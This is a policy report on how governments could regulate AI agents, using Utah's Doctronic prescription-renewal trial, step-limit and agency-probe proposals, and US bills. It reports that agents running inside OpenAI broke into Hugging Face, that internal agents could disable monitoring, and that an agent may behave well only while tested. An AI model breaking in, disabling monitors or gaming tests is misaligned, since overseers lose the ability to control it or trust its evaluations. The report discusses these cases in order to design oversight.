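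Obeying the law is also different from exposing wrongdoing. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) stresses that whistleblowing itself breaks rules, often a duty of secrecy, so an agent that followed every rule might never report anything. Company whistleblower laws, like California's for AI developers, protect people but not agents. Lawfare asks whether legislators could remove the conflict by making reports lawful, for example by having government AI agents automatically alert Congress in suitable cases or comply with its subpoenas. Someone would still have to decide which cases are suitable, and an agent that reported too readily would expose private files.

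Agents can also leave fuller records than officials do. A log of each letter, reply and decision would have settled much of the Dutch argument over who had replied to the tax office. But such a log would restrain the state only if a court or auditor held a copy that the ministry could not edit.

### What governments disclose

Most known government systems are closer to the Dutch risk model than to an agent. American agencies reported more than 2,000 AI projects under President Biden, according to Schneier on Security. One looks for fraudulent bills to public health insurance, a task much like the one that went wrong in the Netherlands. According to Lawfare, AI has not yet transformed the executive branch but probably will.

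American agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, with broad exceptions for defence and intelligence. A citizen can learn from an inventory that a system exists, but not whether it flagged her. Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, can look further. Lawfare doubts that they have the necessary powers and expertise, and notes that the administration has dismissed many inspectors general.

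The Netherlands has had a public register of government algorithms since December 2022, and the Data Protection Authority can investigate and fine public bodies. A state commission has designed a test for public bodies to check their own work for discrimination. According to IamExpat, the national coordinator against discrimination wanted to make the test compulsory for state agencies, but the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, kept it voluntary in 2026.

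## Proposals to regulate agents by risk and competence

Several researchers want to regulate AI agents in a similar way to drivers, pilots and doctors, and Utah has begun to try it. Learner drivers must have a supervisor in the car, pilots qualify separately for each type of airliner, and junior doctors treat patients under a senior colleague before they practise alone. In each case, the authorities consider how much harm people could do and how well they have performed so far, and let them do more as evidence of their competence grows.

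The risk an agent poses does not depend only on its competence. An agent that orders a hospital's medicines might make fewer mistakes than any pharmacist and still need close supervision, because a single mistake could kill a patient. An agent that plays chess badly needs no supervision, because its mistakes do no harm. California's robotaxi permits take account of both risk and competence, but only for driving. Taking account of both is much harder for agents that do many kinds of work, and most proposals so far concentrate on measuring risk.

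### A limit on unsupervised steps

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take before a person steps in. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, is mainly worried about agents that could cause human extinction or an irreversible catastrophe, but regulators could use the same limit to address ordinary harms.

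Existing rules often treat the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough sign of danger. The EU, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Osogami objects that agents now gain much of their skill from computation they do while working. That computation is hard to count, because an agent can save the results of one run for the next and share work with other agents.

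Osogami would count actions instead. Designers choose which actions an agent can take, so they can leave out any that is dangerous by itself, and the remaining danger comes from combinations of actions. He reasons that if experience shows that all runs of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk, then runs of *T* actions carry low risk, and a regulator can allow them. An agent that has not finished after *T* actions would have to stop or continue under careful human supervision.

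If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake at each step, its chance of making at least one is 1.0% over 10 steps, 1.1% over 11, 9.5% over 100 and 63% over 1,000. A good record on 10-step tasks is therefore a fair guide to its performance on 11-step tasks, but a poor guide to tasks of 100 or 1,000 steps.

But the rule requires evidence about all shorter runs, and nobody could test them all. An agent with 20 possible actions at each step can take about 10 trillion different routes through ten steps, so a million test runs would cover at most one in ten million of them. The regulator would have to assume that the untested routes resemble the tested ones, and that assumption is least safe for an agent that is good at finding unusual routes.

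The size of each increase also matters. Raising the limit from 10 steps to 1,000 one step at a time would take 990 rounds of evidence, or 19 years at one round a week. Raising it by 10% each time would take 49 rounds, less than a year. Osogami models his rule on thresholds for training computation, which are ten times apart, and increases of that size would take only two rounds. He intends his rule to slow the growth of autonomy, but nobody yet has a theory of how large an increase is safe.

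Under his scheme, a developer or deployer would file a list of the agent's permitted actions, the proposed step limit, the method of counting steps, and evidence from shorter runs. The regulator would decide whether to allow the agent. Because the firm would choose how to count steps, the hypothetical lender could count "approve these 500 loans" as one action or as 500. If each day's phone call to a borrower started a new run, eleven calls in a week would never reach a per-run limit, so the regulator would need to count actions per borrower over weeks.

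Osogami would add up the actions of agents that work together, but he has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took about 17,600 recorded actions, which 176 agents could do in only 100 steps each. Osogami also suggests that agents count their own steps and shut themselves down. OpenAI has since found that its internal agents could disable monitoring, so a counter outside the agent would be safer.

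### Tests by level of agency

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring an agent's tendencies rather than counting its actions. They treat agency as separate from intelligence. It has three parts in their account, which are how rigidly a system keeps to its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking anyone, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. On this view, a very capable system can have little agency, which would make it more suitable for sensitive work.

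Boddy and Joseph propose to measure these tendencies inside the model with probes, which are simple statistical detectors trained to recognise patterns in the model's internal numbers. Engineers would pick a target between −1 and 1 for each tendency. Software would then add *αv* to the model's internal state *h*, where *v* is the direction associated with, say, persistence and *α* is the size of the push, and adjust *α* until a second probe showed the target value. Earlier researchers used a similar method to change a chatbot's estimate of its user's age and education. Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested their method on agency.

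If the method worked, regulators could require tests before release, like crash tests for cars, in which examiners try to push an agent beyond its approved level. Regulators could also ban any agent above a fixed ceiling and set lower limits for sensitive industries, while insurers could charge more for agents with more agency. An agent in a power station might need high persistence for reliability but little independence. A lender's supervisor might cap the persistence of an agent that collects debts but allow more persistence in one that traces lost payments.

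The lender could not evade such a limit by redefining a step, but the limit would work only if the probes gave reliable readings. A reading of 0.3 would have to mean the same in two companies' models. Boddy and Joseph design their scale to achieve this but have not shown that it does. An inspector would also need to confirm that a lower reading goes with fewer unwanted phone calls. If she can count the calls, she may not need the probe, although it could warn her about behaviour that has not happened yet. A lender that rents its model over the internet cannot see the model's internal numbers, so the developer would have to run the test or give an examiner access.

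### Profiles on four scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents from 0 to 5 on four scales. Autonomy is how far the agent acts without direction. Efficacy is how much it can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity is how well it can break a difficult goal into parts and balance them, and generality is the range of work it can do. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, which develops agents.

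| Scale | Waymo robotaxi | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4: drives itself in certain conditions, with people in reserve | 3: does most tasks alone but relies on people for critical decisions |
| Efficacy | 4: acts directly on the physical world | 3: acts mainly through people, and sometimes through other software |
| Goal complexity | 4: balances safety, speed and comfort | 4: coordinates several objectives over long sequences |
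| Generality | 2: does the related tasks that driving involves | 3: does several different kinds of work |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, but the comparison still shows how the method works. The scores add up to 14 for Waymo and 13 for Claude, so a regulator who used the total would treat them almost alike. The differences between the scales are more useful. Because of Waymo's efficacy, its cars need thorough safety checks before they reach the road, and its narrow range lets one specialist agency judge it. Claude's range is so wide that a fault could appear in a bank, a school and a law firm at once, and no single specialist agency would see all three cases.

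An agent's efficacy score also rises when it gets powerful new tools, but its risk class under the EU's AI Act can stay the same.

The efficacy scale has gaps. It sorts environments into simulated, physical, and those that an agent can affect only through people, so an agent that sends money directly fits none of them. Knight Capital's trading software, for example, caused huge losses without touching a physical object. Agents that only observe score zero in every environment, so one that reads every employee's email would count as powerless. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their scales preliminary and suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility, which would help with the trading example.

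None of the four scales measures competence. Two robotaxi companies could have identical profiles and very different crash rates, so a regulator would also need evidence of how well each agent performs.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah is collecting evidence of that kind about a medical agent. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a start-up whose AI renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Patients confirm that they are in Utah and answer questions about their health, and the company charges $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. The AI can renew 192 drugs, including ones for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, for up to 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

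State and federal laws technically don't allow an AI program to refill prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend particular rules for a limited trial. The agency that regulates the industry must also take part, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In this case that was the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

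Supervision in the trial loosens in stages, as it does in a doctor's training. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes the doctors' role, and Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, reports the number of patients.

| Stage | Patients | What doctors do |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
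| Two | Next 1,000 | Review each renewal soon afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | Check a random sample |

Doctronic must show consistent safety at each stage before it moves to the next. Becker's Hospital Review instead describes stage one as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The difference matters because 250 patients spread evenly over 192 drugs would be between one and two patients per drug.

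### What the first results show

The state has published results for the first five months, when doctors were still approving every renewal. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to doctors, who thought 31% of those referrals were overcautious.

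At these rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests. Doctors would approve about 655 of them and hold back 65. They would also receive 280 difficult cases, about 87 of which did not need a doctor. In stage three, most of the 65 would go straight to the pharmacy. They may not be dangerous, since Doctronic's analysis of the early disagreements put the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". But the company did that analysis itself, and a missing blood test can hide a serious problem.

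Doctronic's doctors also did the reviewing. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the small sample further limits the findings, and reports that the state has started an independent review.

About three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers found ways a person might trick the system, although the office thinks its safeguards protect typical users. Even if 1,250 patients had no serious errors, that would establish with 95% confidence only that the serious error rate is below about 1 in 400. At 100,000 renewals a year, that rate would allow up to 240 serious errors. The first two stages can expose a bad system, but only the sampling in stage three could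 find rare faults.

The state learns much more about Doctronic than New York's enforcers learned about hiring software. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports on how many requests the AI accepted and refused and how often doctors agreed. The company must also submit random excerpts with personal details removed, and report complaints and any harm to patients that it becomes aware of. The limit to harm the company knows about is a weakness, because a patient who falls ill after an unsuitable renewal will probably go to her own doctor or a hospital, and Doctronic may never hear about it. Access to health records could help, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered in May whether to make this access a condition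 of the trial.

### Liability and the medical board's objection

The agreement leaves patients free to sue Doctronic, and the company must cover claims against the two state bodies that signed it. In return, the state will not enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct as long as Doctronic keeps to the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*. A patient harmed by a renewal that followed the agreed protocol therefore could not expect the licensing division to discipline the company. Michelle Mello of Stanford, who wrote the commentary, thinks the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability for such injuries. The company has bought malpractice insurance that holds the AI to a doctor's standard, so a patient who wins a claim may receive compensation.

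The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, a power that most regulators of AI lack. Doctronic would then immediately lose its protection from the rules that the state waived. Ending the agreement is simpler than taking away a doctor's licence.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for an immediate suspension. Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and other drugs. The state refused the next day because doctors were still approving every renewal. That was a good reason during stage one, but the board's objection applies most strongly to the later stages, when many renewals will reach the pharmacy without a doctor's approval.

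The state says that several medical professionals reviewed the trial before launch and that it adopted many of their suggestions. It has invited the board to examine the results. But the board can only advise, so it has no power over the system, even though its members help the state to judge doctors and the system does part of a doctor's job.

The trial's length is also unclear. The draft agreement runs for 12 months from signature. OPEN MINDS's *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* dates the signature to October 2025, in which case the term ended in October 2026 unless the parties extended it, but the medical board dates the agreement to January. Either way, the trial was still in stage one at least five months into its original term.

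### As good as a human?

Utah has not published a pass mark for Doctronic. Reed and colleagues suggest that the best available standard for most work is that an AI should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Professionals could then judge the AI's work, as doctors already judge other doctors. Where objective measures exist, as for reading medical scans, a regulator could set a minimum score and raise it over time.

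Utah's agreement rate comes from a form of this peer review, but the 91% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two doctors would agree about the same files. If they agreed 90% of the time, the AI would be about as reliable as a colleague, but if they agreed 99% of the time, doctors would disagree with the AI nine times as often as with each other.

Reed and colleagues add that society might accept slightly worse performance if it made a scarce service easier to get. Suppose 50 in 1,000 patients run out of blood pressure pills while they wait for a doctor, and only five do with the AI, but the AI renews ten prescriptions that a doctor would have stopped. Whether that is an improvement depends on how dangerous those ten renewals are. Utah's office cannot make this comparison yet because it postponed most of its measurement of benefits to the later stages and has no robust evidence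 of them.

An average can also hide a difference between people and software. A doctor who misunderstands one drug endangers her own patients, but an agent would repeat the same mistake for everyone who takes that drug. Regulators might therefore demand more of an agent than of a person, or set a separate standard for each drug.

### Suppliers and live supervision

A deployer cannot report what its suppliers have not told it. Reed and colleagues would therefore extend duties along the supply chain, starting with contracts. Britain's financial rules already impose such duties on firms that outsource important work. The firm must require its supplier to disclose any development that could materially affect the service, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data and premises. Under a similar rule, the lender's software firm would have to tell the lender about model changes that might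 affect its agent. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist making promises about what an agent will do, because unwanted actions are hard to predict.

Regulators could also supervise important suppliers directly. A company that the British government designates as a critical third party must carry out yearly self-assessments, test its response to hypothetical failures and rehearse for incidents. But the government can designate only suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. A small firm that adapts a model for 20 lenders would not qualify, although it could harm many borrowers. Foreign governments may also object when British rules apply to their companies, and a developer that serves many countries could face contradictory demands.

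Reed and colleagues also want supervisors to see agents' logs, test results and system documents in real time. Supervisors might also have the power to suspend an agent. If a fault affects 1% of the accounts that the lender's agent handles, it harms 30 people a day. A regulator that reads a report every three months could find out after 2,700 people had been harmed, whereas one that checks the logs daily could find out after 30 or 60.

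People could not read that much material, so live supervision would depend on software that flags suspicious cases, like the system that Britain's financial regulator is considering. Live supervision would also give the state a continuous view of private transactions. A live feed from Doctronic would reveal which patients take antidepressants, whereas the monthly reports contain only excerpts with personal details removed. A regulator could reduce this risk to privacy by leaving the full records with the company, in a form the company cannot alter, and opening individual files only when something looks wrong.

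### Three bills in the US Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models, but none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares them. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
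- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The MONITOR Act is the closest to a driving test, but a test before release would come too late for a case like Hugging Face's, where the agents were running inside OpenAI and the main model was unreleased. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the agents. Liability under the SAFE AI Act would not depend on anyone at OpenAI having intended the break-in. But most of the Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of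 2028.

All three bills concern developers, so they would give a regulator little information about how a lender or a clinic uses an approved model. A model can pass a government evaluation and still ring borrowers eleven times a week if a deployer gives it the wrong target. A model would need both approval and a licence for each particular use, much as a government approves a type of aircraft and separately licenses the airline.

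### Registers of agents and what developers publish

Regulators can examine only the agents they can find. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose an independent register that would tie every agent to a legally responsible person or company. Existing technical systems can confirm that an agent is genuine and has permission to use a service, but not who is legally responsible for it. Blycha and colleagues want organisations to accept only registered agents, which would give deployers a reason to register them. An airline, for example, might refuse bookings from unregistered agents.

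Such a register would work best for agents that deal with outsiders. Nobody would turn away an unregistered agent that sorts job applications inside one company, and New York's experience suggests that the company might not disclose it. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff in most organisations already use agents without approval, so many employers could not file a complete list. They list agents outside the system as a limit of their design, and the need for testing in practice as an open question.

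If the register had an entry for every copy of an agent, it would be of little use to a regulator, because a firm may run 1,000 copies for a week. The lender's regulator would get more use from a shorter list of which organisations use agents, for which decisions, and under which licence. That list would also have let New York's researchers distinguish employers that broke the hiring law from those that did not need an audit.

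Voluntary disclosure does not fill the gap. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 leading agents by researchers including Casper and Kolt, found that most developers share little information about safety, evaluations or effects on society. A deployer that wants to choose a safer agent would often have nothing to compare, and an examiner would have to begin its assessment from scratch. Even full disclosure by developers would not show how deployers use the agents. Utah did better by making reports a condition of the waiver that Doctronic needed to operate.

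### Agents that change after the test

A company can replace an agent's model overnight, whereas a human driver remains roughly the same person after a driving test. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a developer makes significant changes to an accepted system without the scrutiny the original version received.

Regulators could license a particular version of an agent for a particular job and require a new test after a major change. Utah's agreement with Doctronic partly does this. Doctronic may not use the waiver for any service outside its proposal, and the office's director must approve changes to the proposal in writing. However, if every small repair needed a new test, a company might leave a known fault in place to avoid the delay.

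Random checks could catch changes that nobody reported. Suppose doctors check 200 renewals a month in stage three. If an update makes 1 renewal in 100 unsafe, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one unsafe renewal. At 1 in 1,000, the chance is only 18%. The checks would find a common fault within a month or two but could miss a rare one for much longer, so the state would still need patients and pharmacists to report problems.

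Osogami points out that an agent may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Checks during real work have the further advantage of making this harder, provided that nothing in the files reveals which ones the examiners will see.

### The cost of a licence

Licences can protect large firms from competition, because a test costs about the same however many customers a firm has. If a competence test cost $400,000, that would be 40 cents per prescription for a company that renewed a million, but $20 per prescription for one that renewed 20,000, five times what Doctronic charges.

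Regulators can reduce this effect by testing low-risk agents lightly and letting small firms gather evidence while they serve a limited number of patients. The staged trial let Doctronic, a start-up, begin with 250 patients. The state could also pay for the tests, although taxpayers would then subsidise products that fail.

A waiver itself gives a company an advantage. Utah stresses that it does not endorse Doctronic, and the agreement bars the company from advertising its participation without approval. But Doctronic's founders are already talking to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri and considering a national route. The first company through a trial supplies much of the evidence that officials use to write the permanent rules, which gives it influence over the standards its competitors will have to meet. The Utah office's official objectives also include fostering innovation as well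 as protecting the public, and a successful trial would help it meet the first. Independent review is therefore more important than for an ordinary licence.

### Examiners who know less than the agent

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. The paper concerns an AI that governs people, but a similar difficulty arises when people regulate an AI much more capable than they are, because they might not understand its reasons or notice its mistakes.

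A state could sometimes license an agent based on its results, without understanding how it reasons. Rost discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's similar view that people can accept an authority by judging its track record. Rost adds that this works only while people can still judge the results independently. A doctor can check whether a prescription renewal was sensible, but it may take years to learn whether an agent chose a good site for a power station.

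Fixed limits are more dependable than competence tests for work that examiners cannot judge in time. Utah does not need to understand Doctronic's reasoning to stop it from dispensing controlled substances. The state can also start with tasks that people know how to check and extend the licence only when examiners can judge the next task. This would exclude agents from some work they could do well, and the benefits lost by excluding them will grow as they improve.

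Reed and colleagues think that only staff at the major AI companies may have the expertise to identify risks across a whole sector, and suggest that regulation might require those companies to do the analysis. Those staff would know the most, but they would be judging their own employers' products. The government would still need enough experts of its own to recognise a misleading analysis.

### Private auditors

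Governments could also leave much of the testing to private firms. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Legislatures would set the required outcomes, and the private regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving them. These regulators could pay engineers more than a public agency can and update their tests faster than a legislature can change a law.

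In New York, employers choose and pay their auditors, and some reportedly never publish the results. An auditor that depends on its clients for income has a reason to be lenient, and competition can make this worse if companies look for the easiest test.

A regulator could remove much of that incentive by assigning auditors to companies, paying them from a common fee and receiving every result directly. It could also repeat a small share of the audits itself. If it rechecked one audit in 20, an auditor that wrongly passed one agent would have a 5% chance of being caught, and one that wrongly passed 40 would have an 87% chance. Because each auditor examines many companies, a small public agency could supervise auditors much more thoroughly than it could supervise thousands of deployers.

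The agency would still need staff who can repeat an audit properly. New York's enforcers missed most of the potential problems the state Comptroller's staff found. Private auditors can reduce the number of experts a government needs, but a government with none would have to trust the auditors' findings.
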